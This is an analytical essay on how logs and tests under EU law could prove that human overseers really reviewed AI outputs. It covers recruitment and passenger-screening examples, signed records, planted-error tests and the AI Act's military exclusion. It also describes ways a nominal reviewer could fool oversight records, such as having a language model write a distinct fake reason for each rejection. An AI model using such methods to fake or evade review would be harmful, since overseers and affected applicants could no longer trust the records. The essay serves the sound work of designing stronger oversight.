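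Override rates become less useful as AI systems improve. When four out of five matches are wrong, a reviewer who confirms everything stands out within days. If only one output in 500 is wrong, a careful reviewer and one who never looks will both confirm almost everything, and telling them apart could take thousands of decisions.

The European figures also combine units that may work very differently. A rate of 81% could come from one unit that rejects 95% of its matches and another that rejects 30%. Article 20 of the directive requires states to report at least the number of passengers whose data they collected and exchanged, and the number they identified for further examination. It does not expressly require them to report how many matches officers rejected. The Commission warns that the national statistics are not fully standardised and so are not suited to "hard quantitative analysis".

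### Justifying each consultation

Outside passenger screening, police forces must follow the Law Enforcement Directive, Directive 2016/680. Its Article 25 requires automated systems to log at least the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal data. The logs of consultations and disclosures must make it possible to establish "the justification, date and time" and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data.

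The justification helps mainly against misuse. If an officer looks up her former husband, the log should show that she had no case to justify it. The justification is less useful for showing oversight, because it gives her reason for opening a record but not what she concluded from it. "Review of match 4471" is a complete justification even if she closes the record after two seconds. The wording also leaves open whether she must enter a reason herself or the software can supply one from a case number.

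Consultation logs are still some of the better automatic evidence of whether an officer examined a match. They are comparable to the entries for opening a candidate's page in the recruitment example. If an officer confirmed a match and the log contains no consultation of the underlying record, she very probably did not look at it. But the log can't be used this way if the software displays the record beside every match and logs each display as a consultation.

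Article 25 also applies when police use a high-risk AI system. For a face recognition search, it could show when officers opened the photographs, which the AI Act's minimum fields for biometric systems omit. It would not cover the football club, which is not a law enforcement authority. The Council of the European Union's *Council position and findings on the evaluation and review* (2025) predicts that the interplay of the AI Act and the Law Enforcement Directive will raise "a number of complex legal questions".

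The two directives differ on who can use the records. Article 25 permits the use of logs in criminal proceedings, so a defendant could request them in order to challenge how police handled a match. The PNR Directive limits the use of its records to verification, self-monitoring, data integrity and security, and auditing. A court reviewing whether a screening decision was lawful could reasonably treat its review as verification, and it would need the records to examine the grounds and evidence as the Court of Justice requires.

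### Where Article 12 requires less

Unlike the AI Act, neither directive sets detailed duties on how providers design a system, but both go further than the Act's general logging rule in requiring records of what people do.

| | Article 12(2) of the AI Act | PNR Directive, as the court interprets it | Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the overseer was | No express requirement | Who consulted or disclosed the data, as far as possible | The same |
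| Whether they acted on this output | Arguably, a record of the approval | Documentation of the review and a record of any disclosure | A record of any disclosure |
| Whether they examined it | Probably nothing | Purpose and time of each consultation, and documentation that lets others verify the review | Justification and time of each consultation |
| Whether they could have decided otherwise | Nothing | Nothing directly, but the review criteria show when an officer should reject a match | Nothing |

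The records differ most in their purpose. Article 12(2) calls for logging events that help people monitor the AI system, whereas the PNR documentation must make it possible to verify that the human review was lawful. A provider of recruitment software can therefore plausibly comply with Article 12 without recording the recruiter's reasons, but a passenger information unit will find it hard to show that it follows the judgment if it leaves out its officers' reasons.

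The unit must also keep its records of consultations for five years, compared with the AI Act's six-month minimum. But the five-year period in Article 13(6) does not expressly cover the documentation of the review, which would be more valuable evidence. Article 12(5) of the directive also requires the unit to delete the result of a confirmed match once it has informed the other authorities. The unit may keep a rejected match for longer, so that the software does not flag the same innocent person again. Read literally, the rule lets the unit keep the results that passengers have least reason to dispute. A unit could meet both the duty to document the review and the duty to delete the result by removing the result from its working database and keeping the officer's reasons in a separate audit file.

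The bookings may also be deleted. The directive sets a five-year retention period for passenger data, with names and contact details masked after six months. The European Data Protection Board explains that the court has since ruled out applying the five-year period indiscriminately to all passengers. Earlier deletion protects travellers' privacy, but an inspector might then be unable to see what was in a booking that an officer had consulted for four minutes.

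### Evidence of compliance

Most of the evidence concerns national laws, not what officers do. The European Commission reported that by 2020 every member state bound by the directive had written the duty to review matches into its law. The states put this duty into practice through the design of their IT systems and through internal procedures that require manual verification. The Commission did not report how carefully officers examine the matches.

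The rules on records had more gaps. All states had adopted a duty to keep them, but the Commission found these faults in the details:

- Three states had not correctly adopted the rules on what information the records must contain.
- Three others allowed people to use the records for additional purposes.
- Three had no rule on how long to keep them, and two had set the wrong period.
- One had not required units to give the supervisory authority access, and two had done so incorrectly.

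These findings predate the judgment, so they cannot show whether units now document individual reviews. The Council of the European Union's *Improving compliance with the judgment in case C-817/19* (2022), a presidency discussion paper, invited governments to consider how all of them could comply. In March 2025, nearly three years after the ruling, the European Data Protection Board was still urging national legislators to amend their laws "as soon as possible". Its statement has recommendations under six headings, including retention and travellers' rights, but no heading concerns documenting individual reviews.

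The unit's data protection officer and the national supervisory authority are best placed to find out more. The officer has access to all the data the unit processes, and the authority can request the unit's records and carry out audits. Either could sample confirmed matches and check whether each has a consultation entry and a reason that fits the review criteria.

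## Proposals for records that would show a review took place

Passenger information units must document their reviews, but the Court of Justice did not specify what the documentation must contain. Researchers and software makers have made more detailed proposals for AI systems, including extra log entries, better protection against tampering, and tests of whether overseers notice mistakes. The recruitment log is a difficult case for all these proposals, because its eight entries would be identical whether the recruiter compared the shortlist with her own reading of 400 applications or spent the time in a meeting.

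### Logging the interaction

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that when people and AI share high-risk work, a provider does not meet the requirements of Article 12 by logging only system events, such as inputs, outputs and tool calls. The paper's reason is that many serious failures come from a breakdown between the person and the software, not from one bad output. For example, a recruiter may assume that the software has checked applicants' qualifications, while its designers expected her to check them.

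The paper proposes a minimum set of records about the interaction. Two of its terms, "grounding" and "repair", come from research on conversation. Grounding means making sure both sides understand each other, and repair means correcting a misunderstanding. The table shows one way to fill in the proposed records for shortlist 58.

| Proposed record | Possible entry for shortlist 58 | Does it differ between the two afternoons? |
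|---|---|---|
| Authority transitions | Control of the list passes to "recruiter-07" at 14:06:20 and back to the software at 14:41:50 | No |
| Declared and observed role of the system | Declared: recommends candidates. Observed: recruiters approved the last 57 shortlists unchanged | No |
| Oversight checkpoints | Recruiter ticks "I have reviewed this shortlist" | No, if she ticks the box both times |
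| Repair episodes | None | No, because the careful recruiter corrected her own list, outside the software |
| Grounding signals | Recruiter opens the page of applicant 12 | No |
| Final decision ownership | "recruiter-07", for all 400 applicants | No |

An employer could therefore adopt the whole schema and still be unable to tell the two afternoons apart. But some of these records would help applicant 173. If the ownership entry names the recruiter for all 400 applicants, the applicant can ask what the recruiter did to decide on her rejection. If it names the software for the 380 rejections, the employer has nearly admitted that those were automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The record of the system's observed role could also show that a tool sold as advisory was in practice choosing the candidates.

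The checkpoint would be more useful if it required something an inattentive recruiter could not easily supply. Before accepting the approval, the software could require her to name the strongest applicant below the cut-off and explain why that person should not be interviewed. The careful recruiter could answer from her notes in a minute, but the inattentive one would have to open some of the 380 applications or invent an answer, which the employer could later check against the application.

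Few published designs explain where their checkpoints are. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring records, six clearly showed where checkpoints were placed, and four clearly showed independent checking of results. The researchers chose documents with a lot of technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and companies may use controls that they do not publish. They caution against adding approvals everywhere, because people who must constantly approve things get into the habit of doing so without thinking. They would concentrate attention on points such as the moment before a step that is hard to reverse, which in recruitment would be sending the rejections.

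*Traccia* (2026) presents an existing governance platform that records less than the ICML schema. It stores the approval decision, the reviewer's identity and any comments. The paper makes a larger claim for these records, however, saying that they put Article 14's oversight requirement into practice by linking an automated decision to the person who approved it. This link shows who the overseer was and whether they acted on the output, but not whether they examined it.

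The ICML paper illustrates its schema with an invented hiring workflow and a real dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable because its website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, so a record of who was responsible for the answer would have been relevant. But no employee had reviewed the answer, and a screenshot was enough to prove what the chatbot wrote. The case is therefore little evidence of whether the schema could expose a nominal review, and neither example tested the schema in a working organisation.

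The paper's claim about Article 12 is also hard to reconcile with the wording of the Act, which expressly requires the names of verifiers only for remote biometric identification. The best support for the claim is the article's aim of helping deployers monitor the system. Standards could settle the matter, and the paper offers its schema for that purpose, but the schema is probably too late for the first edition of the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports that the final ballot on the standard began on 28 August 2026. At that stage, national bodies normally vote on the text without reopening its technical content.

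### Janssen's test for legal evidence

Jeroen Janssen, in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, accepts that a bare log may satisfy Article 12 and bases his argument on Article 14 instead. If the ICML paper is right, a provider that leaves out the interaction records breaks the law, but if Janssen is right, the provider may have complied, and the employer has a lawful log that cannot prove oversight.

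Janssen first defines when a record answers a question. Let D be a yes-or-no question about particular events, and E the record. E answers D if some procedure f, applied to E alone, gives the correct answer in every case that D covers. No such procedure exists if the answer depends on something E does not contain.

For the two afternoons, let D be the question "Did the recruiter examine the shortlist before approving it?" The correct answer is yes for one afternoon and no for the other, but E is the same for both. Any procedure must give the same answer, f(E), both times, so it is wrong about one of them. Neither an auditor nor an AI system can solve this problem by analysing the eight entries better.

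The criterion that Janssen derives from this definition covers questions of the form "Did an event of legal category C stand in relation R to another event?" To answer such a question, a record must contain two things:

- a typing, which assigns the recorded events to the legal category, for example by marking a click as an act of the assigned overseer;
- the relation on which the answer depends, such as which output the overseer acted on, or whether their authority was valid at that moment.

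Janssen applies the criterion to four questions, one of which is whether a human was able to intervene. That depends on whether somebody had the authority and enough time to intervene when the decision was made. A bare log shows that the system acted, but not who could have stopped it or how long they had. At minimum, Janssen would add a record of the person's authority at the time and the period in which they could intervene.

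For shortlist 58, the added entry might read: "recruiter-07, assigned overseer, may add or remove candidates; no e-mails before approval; window 14:06:20 to 14:41:50." This is better evidence than anything in the original log of whether the recruiter could have decided otherwise. But it lists only her permissions in the software, not what her manager expected of her.

The entry would also be the same on both afternoons, because both recruiters were able to intervene. The log could show whether anyone examined application 173 only if it linked a human act to that specific application before the release at 14:41:53.

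Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient. A record can contain both elements and still be incomplete, selective or false, and the overseer it names may be incompetent or may intervene too late. He says the criterion provides legibility but not truthfulness. He also does not apply it to evaluative and statistical questions, such as whether a system is fair.

Janssen's definition sets a higher standard than courts usually do, because it requires a procedure that is right in every case, while a court can reach a finding from incomplete evidence. A loan officer might have read a file on paper before clicking "confirm" after six seconds, so by that definition the log does not show whether she examined it. A court could still infer that she did not, especially if the bank offered no other explanation. Uber lost against three drivers because it explained too little about its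 reviews, not because a record proved that nobody had carried them out. The definition is therefore more useful for designing a log than for predicting how a court will rule.

Janssen has planned an experiment to test the criterion. Three panels of practitioners, with expertise in fields such as data protection and auditing, would answer the same questions about cases drawn from European enforcement over automated decisions. Each panel would see a different record:

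| Panel | Record |
|---|---|
| A | A log of events, times and permissions |
| B | The same log, plus a graph of how the events are connected |
| C | A record with both the connections and the legal categories |

Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine", and the researchers would compare their answers with those of two independent coders. Janssen expects panel C to do best and panel A worst on questions that depend on a relation. If panel A did as well as panel C on those questions, he would treat the criterion as false or trivial in this setting. When he published the report in July 2026, he had not recruited participants or fixed the size of the panels, so there are no results.

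A good result for panel C would not be very surprising, since that panel would receive more of the relevant information. Researchers would also prepare the records from cases whose answers they know, so the experiment could show that experts can read a typed record, but not that employers would fill one in honestly.

### Signed records and written reasons

Tamper-evident logging addresses one kind of dishonesty, altering a record after the event. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that Article 12 prescribes no format, so a provider may use an ordinary database that the deployer can edit. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission discussion site by the maker of a signing tool, argues that such a log is only the operator's account of its own behaviour, which an outsider can read but cannot check.

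The tool produces a signed receipt for each action an AI agent takes:

1. The software writes the action in a standard format, so that anyone with the same inputs can reproduce exactly the same data.
2. It signs the data with a private key and gives the receipt the next number in a sequence.
3. It marks the last receipt, so that nobody can quietly cut off the end.
4. An outsider checks the signatures with the public key and a verifier that shares no code with the original tool.

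This would catch some manipulation of the recruitment log. An employer might delete the entry showing that the shortlist was displayed at 14:06:20, so that nobody could calculate how long the recruiter had before approving it. The deletion would leave a gap in the numbering, and the verifier would report a missing receipt. Changing the time of the approval would invalidate its signature.

The protection depends on who holds the private key. An employer that holds it could write and sign a whole new sequence without being detected, unless someone outside already had a copy or a digital fingerprint of the original. Gaps in the numbering show only that entries the software once wrote are missing. If the recruiter never opened application 173, the software never wrote a receipt for it, so there would be no gap.

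A signature also protects false entries, such as a tick beside "I have reviewed this shortlist" from a recruiter who read nothing. The post describes software that anyone can inspect, but it gives no example of a dispute in which a court or authority relied on a receipt as evidence of human oversight.

Kainan and Hershman would add a gate to their signed records of software development, so that a change to a program could not move to the next stage without a verifiable record of how it was made. Recruitment software could likewise hold back the 380 rejections until it had a signed record of a review. This would prevent an employer from skipping the record, but it would also give a hurried recruiter a reason to create one without reviewing anything. Kainan and Hershman's format requires the name of an accountable owner, but the names of human reviewers are optional. In their example, the owner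 and the reviewer are the same person. They describe the system's components but do not report putting it into operation.

Written reasons would contain more information than a tick box. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, recommends them in *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI. It says organisations should log human reviewers' decisions, what the reviewers considered, and each override with the reasons for it. The guidance is not binding in the EU, but it covers the kind of explanation that Uber could not give the Amsterdam court.

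However, a recruiter can supply reasons without having reviewed anything. She could paste "Experience does not match the role" for all 380 rejected applicants, and it would fit most of them. An employer can search for repeated sentences, but she could have a language model write a different one for each applicant in a few minutes. Every reason might be accurate and cite facts from the right CV even if she had read none of the CVs. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that took an action may also produce the explanation used to justify it. If the recruiter used a button in the ranking software to draft her reasons, they would come from the system she was supposed to oversee.

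If a recruiter records her judgement before seeing the software's output, it is harder for her to copy that output. On the careful afternoon, she had already made her own list of people to interview. If she had uploaded it before opening shortlist 58, a signed receipt could have proved that the list existed before 14:06:20, and the two afternoons would have left different records. The receipt would not have shown whether she wrote the list herself or asked another AI system to write it. The method is also slow, since reading 400 applications took her two days, and the employer bought the software to save that time. The employer could instead ask her to judge a random sample of 40 applications before showing her the ranking.

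### Planting errors in live work

Airport security officers who examine X-ray images of baggage almost never see a real bomb, so a log in which an officer passes every bag does not show whether the officer was paying attention. A log of unchanged approvals is ambiguous in the same way. Many airports therefore insert images of threats into the officers' normal work, a method called threat image projection, which provides evidence of attention that does not depend on what the officer writes.

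The EU's aviation security rules, in the 2015 text published by EUR-Lex, specify how such a system must work. The software projects a fictional weapon into the image of a real bag, or shows a prepared image of a whole bag that contains one. It must not warn the officer beforehand, but a message reveals the planted image after the officer responds or fails to respond. Officers log in with a unique identifier, and the system must be able to store each person's results for at least 12 months. Any other software that automatically clears simple images must not clear the planted ones.

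This record measures examination because an officer who is not looking cannot tell which images contain a threat. Suppose an overseer examines a share e of the cases and notices a planted error in an examined case with probability d. If she never catches an error without looking, the share of planted errors she catches is c = e × d. Since d cannot exceed 1, she must have examined at least a share c of the planted cases. An overseer who catches 90% of planted errors may have examined every planted case and missed one error in ten, or examined 90% of them and missed none, but she cannot have examined only half.

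The calculation fails if the recruiter can catch errors by rejecting candidates at random. If she removed half of all candidates without reading anything, she would also remove about half of the planted ones. The employer must therefore also count how many suitable candidates she removes. The airport rules deal with this by requiring a message when an officer responds to a bag and the system had projected nothing into it.

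For recruitment, the provider could create fictional applicants. Some would lack the required accounting qualification but receive a falsely high score that put them among the top 20, and the recruiter should remove them. Others would be well qualified but receive a score below the cut-off, and she should include them. Before any e-mails went out, the software would reveal which applicants were fictional and delete them from the list.

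Applicant 173 would care most about the planted applicants below the cut-off, since her complaint is that nobody noticed her. The present screen shows only the 20 names above the cut-off, so a recruiter would find none of the planted applicants, however carefully she read. That result would be evidence about the interface more than about the recruiter's diligence. It would show the employer that its human check could not correct a wrongful rejection, which the employer could not learn from any number of approvals in the log.

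#### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the recruiter removes 45 of 50 unqualified fictional applicants. Her catch rate is 90%, but another 50 tests might have given a different result. The table shows the range in which her long-run rate plausibly lies, calculated as a 95% confidence interval with the Wilson method. The calculation treats the tests as independent and equally difficult.

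| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

If she catches 45 of 50 planted errors, the employer can be fairly confident that she examines more than three quarters of the candidates on her shortlists. Ten tests would be too few to rule out that she skips a third of the candidates. If the software planted one error in each shortlist and she handled one shortlist a week, 50 tests would take almost a year. A bank officer who decides 100 applications a day could complete 50 tests in ten days if the software planted one error in every 20 applications.

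A catch rate describes her work in general and does not prove that she examined shortlist 58. She may have reviewed it on one of her few careless afternoons. The evidence is stronger if shortlist 58 contained a planted error, such as a fictional applicant who should be removed. If she removed the applicant, she very probably examined at least that candidate's details. If she left the applicant in, the case against the employer is strong. Suppose half of her reviews are careful, and a careful review catches 90% of planted errors while a nominal one catches none. Out of 100 reviews, 5 careful ones and all 50 nominal ones would miss the error, so only 5 of the 55 reviews that missed it, or about 9%, would be careful.

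#### Results from an airport

Of these proposals, only planted errors have long been in routine use. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screening officers at one European airport caught an average of 88% of planted threats. At many airports, officers whose detection rate falls below a minimum must stop screening until they have had more training and passed a test.

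The researchers asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the airport's planted images. The officers judged 34% unrealistic, either because the software had placed the object badly or because no attacker would have hidden it there. The share was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags. Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the 88% detection rate probably overstates how often officers would catch a real threat. The rates are still useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on planted images also do better in a separate certification test.

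Fictional applicants could have the same weakness. If the provider wrote them all from one template, recruiters might learn to recognise the template and stop checking qualifications. Their catch rate would rise while their reviews got worse. A missing accounting qualification is also easy to notice, and a recruiter who catches it may still miss a qualified person whose CV the software misread.

Planting errors also changes the work it measures. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and one purpose of the airport system is to show officers threats more often so that they stay alert. A recruiter who expects a fictional applicant in every shortlist will probably read more carefully. This benefits real applicants while the tests continue, but the catch rate cannot show how carefully she read before they began. The employer would also collect months of her performance scores, which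 raises the same privacy concerns as detailed logs of her page views.

The ICO suggests that organisations consider a related method for AI, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, to check that human review is meaningful. It reports no results from this method. The airport results may not transfer well, because missing a gun in a bag is always an error, whereas recruiters can reasonably disagree about who deserves an interview.

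### Testing instead of checklists

Planting errors in live work is one way to measure whether oversight is effective. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) consider more generally how an auditor could test this. They expect methods to range from checklists to experiments with the people who oversee a system.

One checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. The gap-finding framework *ComplianceAtlas* similarly flags a system if overseers cannot separately disregard, override and reverse an output in the time available, or if no interface lets them understand the system and intervene. These checks are useful for establishing whether oversight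 is possible, but the employer in the recruitment example could pass them on both afternoons, so passing them doesn't show that a review took place.

In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers counted how often they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and corrected the decision properly. Langer and colleagues also suggest comparing different designs for oversight. Suppose ten recruiters each review ten shortlists on the current screen, and ten others review the same shortlists on a screen that also shows the five applicants just below the cut-off. For every shortlist, one of those five has the best qualifications but a low score because the software misread the CV. If the first group adds none of its 100 misread applicants to the shortlists and the second adds 70, the employer has good evidence for changing the screen.

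In such an experiment, unlike with errors planted in live work, the recruiters know it is a test and may read more carefully than usual. The result shows what they can notice with this software, but planted errors give a better idea of what they usually notice.

Langer and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. Experiments are expensive and require researchers who know how to study people, and small companies rarely employ them. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody has settled whether a company should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. A provider could spread the cost by testing recruiters from many customers together, but it would then learn less about the workload and management at any one customer.

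Some requirements also have no correct answer to score the overseer against. Researchers can agree that a candidate without the required qualification should not be on a shortlist, but they may disagree about whether the shortlist is fair, because definitions of fairness conflict. If the software slightly lowers the scores of applicants from one background, the error may not be visible in any single candidate's score, and a recruiter could pass every test while approving a biased ranking each week.

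The researchers propose combining the approaches, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would keep costs down, but a checklist can also give a clear but misleading result. For example, it would pass a recruiter who has good training and a working "reject" button but never reads the applications. A small random sample of employers could undergo an experiment regardless of their checklist results. The researchers' workshop position paper reports no trial of either approach.

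They also warn that without concrete standards a company can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight. Setting the pass mark before the test would make that harder, but Article 14 does not specify one. An employer whose recruiters caught 60% of planted errors would have to decide whether this was effective oversight. An authority could later ask to see that result, while an employer that never ran the test would have no result to explain.

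## Military and national security systems outside the Act

Article 2(3) excludes systems with exclusively military, defence or national security purposes from the AI Act, so the duties to log, to design for oversight and to assign an overseer do not apply to them. An authority investigating an employer can ask for its recruitment software's logs, even if they show little about the recruiter, but it cannot use the Act to ask an army for the logs of a system that proposes targets.

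### What Article 2(3) excludes

The paragraph has three parts, and the July 2026 amendment changed none of them, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows.

Under the opening part, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work. On this wording, a private company that analyses phone records for an intelligence service is in the same position as the service itself.

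The Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as a company sells or supplies them, or somebody uses them, "exclusively" for the military, for defence or for national security. The words "in so far" allow a system to be outside the Act for one use and inside it for another. "Exclusively" means that a provider with civilian customers cannot avoid the Act by also selling the system to a military. The exclusion applies "with or without modification", so it can cover an army's use of an unmodified commercial product.

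The last part deals with systems abroad. The Act normally applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if somebody uses the system's output in the Union. Suppose an American company analyses satellite images on its own servers and sends a European army a list of suspected missile sites. The Act applies to neither the company nor the army, because the company has never put the system on the EU market and the army uses the list only for defence.

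The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) says that the purpose matters in each case, regardless of the type of organisation. The guidelines are not binding and deal mainly with the practices the Act bans, but they interpret the same paragraph. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission's guidelines emphasise reading the exclusions narrowly.

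### The reasons for the exclusion

*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act gives different reasons for excluding military and national security systems. For military systems, it cites the EU treaties, which treat defence policy separately, and public international law, which it calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. For national security systems, it cites the treaty rule that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, as well as the services' operational needs and national rules.

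The treaty argument for excluding military systems is strong. The Act is based on the EU's powers over the internal market and data protection. A power to harmonise the rules for selling software is an awkward basis for regulating how commanders approve strikes, and governments would probably have challenged a law that did so.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. This duty to check is in some ways stricter than Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires only that a system enable people to oversee it. But the protocol does not require a log that would let an outsider tell whether the planners checked anything.

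Finabel (2026), an organisation of European land forces, concludes that no binding legislation governs the use of AI in conflict, either in the EU or internationally. This is true of laws written specifically for AI, but the general law of war still binds an army whatever software it uses.

### Three systems on either side of the line

The examples below assume that the high-risk rules have begun to apply. Unless stated otherwise, they also assume that each system is new and that the police uses are high-risk.

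| System | Article 12: logging | Article 14: design for oversight | Article 26: duties of the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting aid built for an army | No | No | No |
| Face recognition sold to police and an army | Yes, for the provider | Yes, for the provider | Yes for the police, no for the army's military uses |
| Military system later lent to police | Yes, for the police use | Yes, for the police use | Yes, for the police |

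#### A targeting aid built for an army

A company writes software that searches drone footage for vehicles and proposes which ones to attack, and it sells the software only to armies. None of the three articles applies to the company or its customers, even if a contractor operates the software for an army.

The company may still build a log, because engineers need one to find faults and the army may ask for one. But the AI Act does not require one, and no market surveillance authority could demand it.

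#### Face recognition sold to police and an army

Another company sells the same face recognition product to a police force and an army. Under Recital 24, a system placed on the market for both excluded and ordinary purposes falls within the Act, and the provider must ensure that it complies. The provider must therefore design the product so that it can log who verified each search and supports the two-person check.

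Police who use a biometric identification system must keep its logs, assign competent overseers and, unless national law exempts them, have two people verify a match. An army that uses the same product to search for enemy soldiers has none of these duties. Its software can still record two verifiers' names, but the army may switch that function off.

Whether the Act applies to the army depends on why the army uses the product. If its military police used it to investigate thefts from a barracks, that would probably be law enforcement, and Article 26 would apply to those searches. An inspector would need to know which searches were for law enforcement, but the minimum log fields for face recognition do not include the purpose of a search.

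In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that companies with both military and civilian customers will have to develop at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. "Have to" seems too strong, since an army may use the compliant product under the recital. A company might still choose to make a military version without the logging, which would be outside the Act if it were sold only to armies. But Vogiatzoglou also predicts that separate products may not be profitable, which is some reason to expect that armies will often receive the logging functions anyway.

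#### A military system lent to police

An army might use a system that finds a person's face in recorded drone footage, then lend it to police for three weeks to trace a suspected robber. Under the recital, even temporary use for law enforcement brings a military system within the Act. The organisation using it for the new purpose, here the police, must make sure that it complies, unless it already does. The European Commission adds that the organisation must verify this before the new use starts.

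The police therefore have more duties than an ordinary customer. They are deployers under Article 26, and they may also become the provider, because the Act transfers the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. They would then be responsible for the logging and oversight design of software they did not write. If the software does not store verifiers' names, keeping a list on paper would not comply with Article 12, which requires automatic recording, so the police must have the software changed or not use it.

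The police could argue that they have until August 2030 to comply, because they are a public authority, the system has been in service since 2026, and lending it did not alter its design. This argument has some force, but the Act defines "putting into service" as supply for first use for the system's intended purpose, and nobody supplied this system for police work until 2029. Neither the recital nor the guidelines address the point.

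Such transfers are a realistic prospect. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, published by Tech Policy Press, Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University warns that civilian and military AI are becoming harder to distinguish, and notes that some European companies make military AI and also supply the police. He says the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. That is a fair description of the articles, but recital 24 addresses them at some length. The more serious problem is that an authority cannot ask for the logs until it learns that the police have borrowed a military system.

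### How far "national security" stretches

Critics objected to the exclusion while the Act was still a proposal. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) pointed out that nobody had defined "military purposes", and asked whether they included peace-keeping, post-conflict stabilisation or helping other countries fight terrorism. The final Act does not define the term either. A defence ministry might use the ranking software from the recruitment example to hire a civilian accountant. This looks like an ordinary purpose, but the ministry could argue that everything it does serves defence. If it were right, the Act would not require it to assign an overseer to the shortlist or to keep the log.

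In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about the retention of communications data, the Court of Justice defined national security as the state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise the country. The European Commission's guidelines cite the court's other rulings that road safety and the organisation of the courts are not matters of national security, and that a government cannot make EU law inapplicable just by adopting a measure for national security reasons.

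These rulings exclude the most far-fetched claims but leave many cases close to police work in doubt. Vogiatzoglou shows that EU law defines public security, which the Act covers, in terms very similar to national security. The court distinguishes a threat to national security by its nature, its seriousness and the specific circumstances, whereas public security also covers the general and permanent risk of tensions or serious crime. She objects that nobody can apply this test in advance, because a company designing a product does not know which threats its customers will face.

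Suppose an intelligence service and a police force both run a face search for a man they suspect of planning a bombing. The police are trying to prevent a crime, and the Commission's guidelines place every use for that purpose within the Act. The guidelines also include searches by Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency. The intelligence service's search falls outside the Act because the service is gathering intelligence to protect the state. If both searches wrongly identify the same man, the police log may name the two people who verified the match, but the Act does not require the intelligence service to record who verified its result.

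Governments therefore have an incentive to describe police or border work as national security. Verfassungsblog cites civil society groups that fear this, particularly in border management, and recalls the scandal over Pegasus, spyware whose use governments justified on security grounds. The exclusion also makes false national security claims harder to detect. A court deciding whether a search served national security would want to know who ran it, which database they searched and what they did with the result, but the Act does not require the excluded user to record these details.

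Vogiatzoglou's main legal objection is that Article 2(3) also excludes private contractors, which arguably conflicts with case law that ranks above the Act. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the court limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity. If a state requires companies to process data, EU law applies to what the companies do.

A government could reasonably answer that the court was interpreting privacy legislation that already covered the companies, and was preventing states from escaping it. The legislators who wrote the AI Act were setting the scope of a new law, and it is not obvious that the treaties required them to cover intelligence contractors. No court has yet ruled on the question.

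Her point about data protection is stronger, because the exclusion leaves data protection laws in place. Those laws have their own national security exceptions, but the court's limits apply to them. If an intelligence service obtains footage from a private railway company, the GDPR still requires the company to account for its own handling of the footage. That account might show that the company handed over the images, but it probably wouldn't show whether an analyst at the service looked at both faces before confirming a match.

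### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 deaths, including 120 children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

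US forces were choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir. It analyses satellite, drone and radar data together with intelligence reports to identify potential targets, and supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary on the website Foreign Policy In Focus.

Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. EconoTimes summarises the most detailed account, by Bloomberg. Military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven recommended it as a target. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. The Pentagon had not released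 its findings by 26 November, so AI's role remains unresolved.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. But this answers only one of the four questions, whether somebody acted on the output. The reported causes concern whether that person examined it, and they point to different failures:

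- An officer may have opened the target file and read it carefully, but every document in it described a military site because the records were years old.
- An officer may have approved the target because Maven recommended it, without opening the file.
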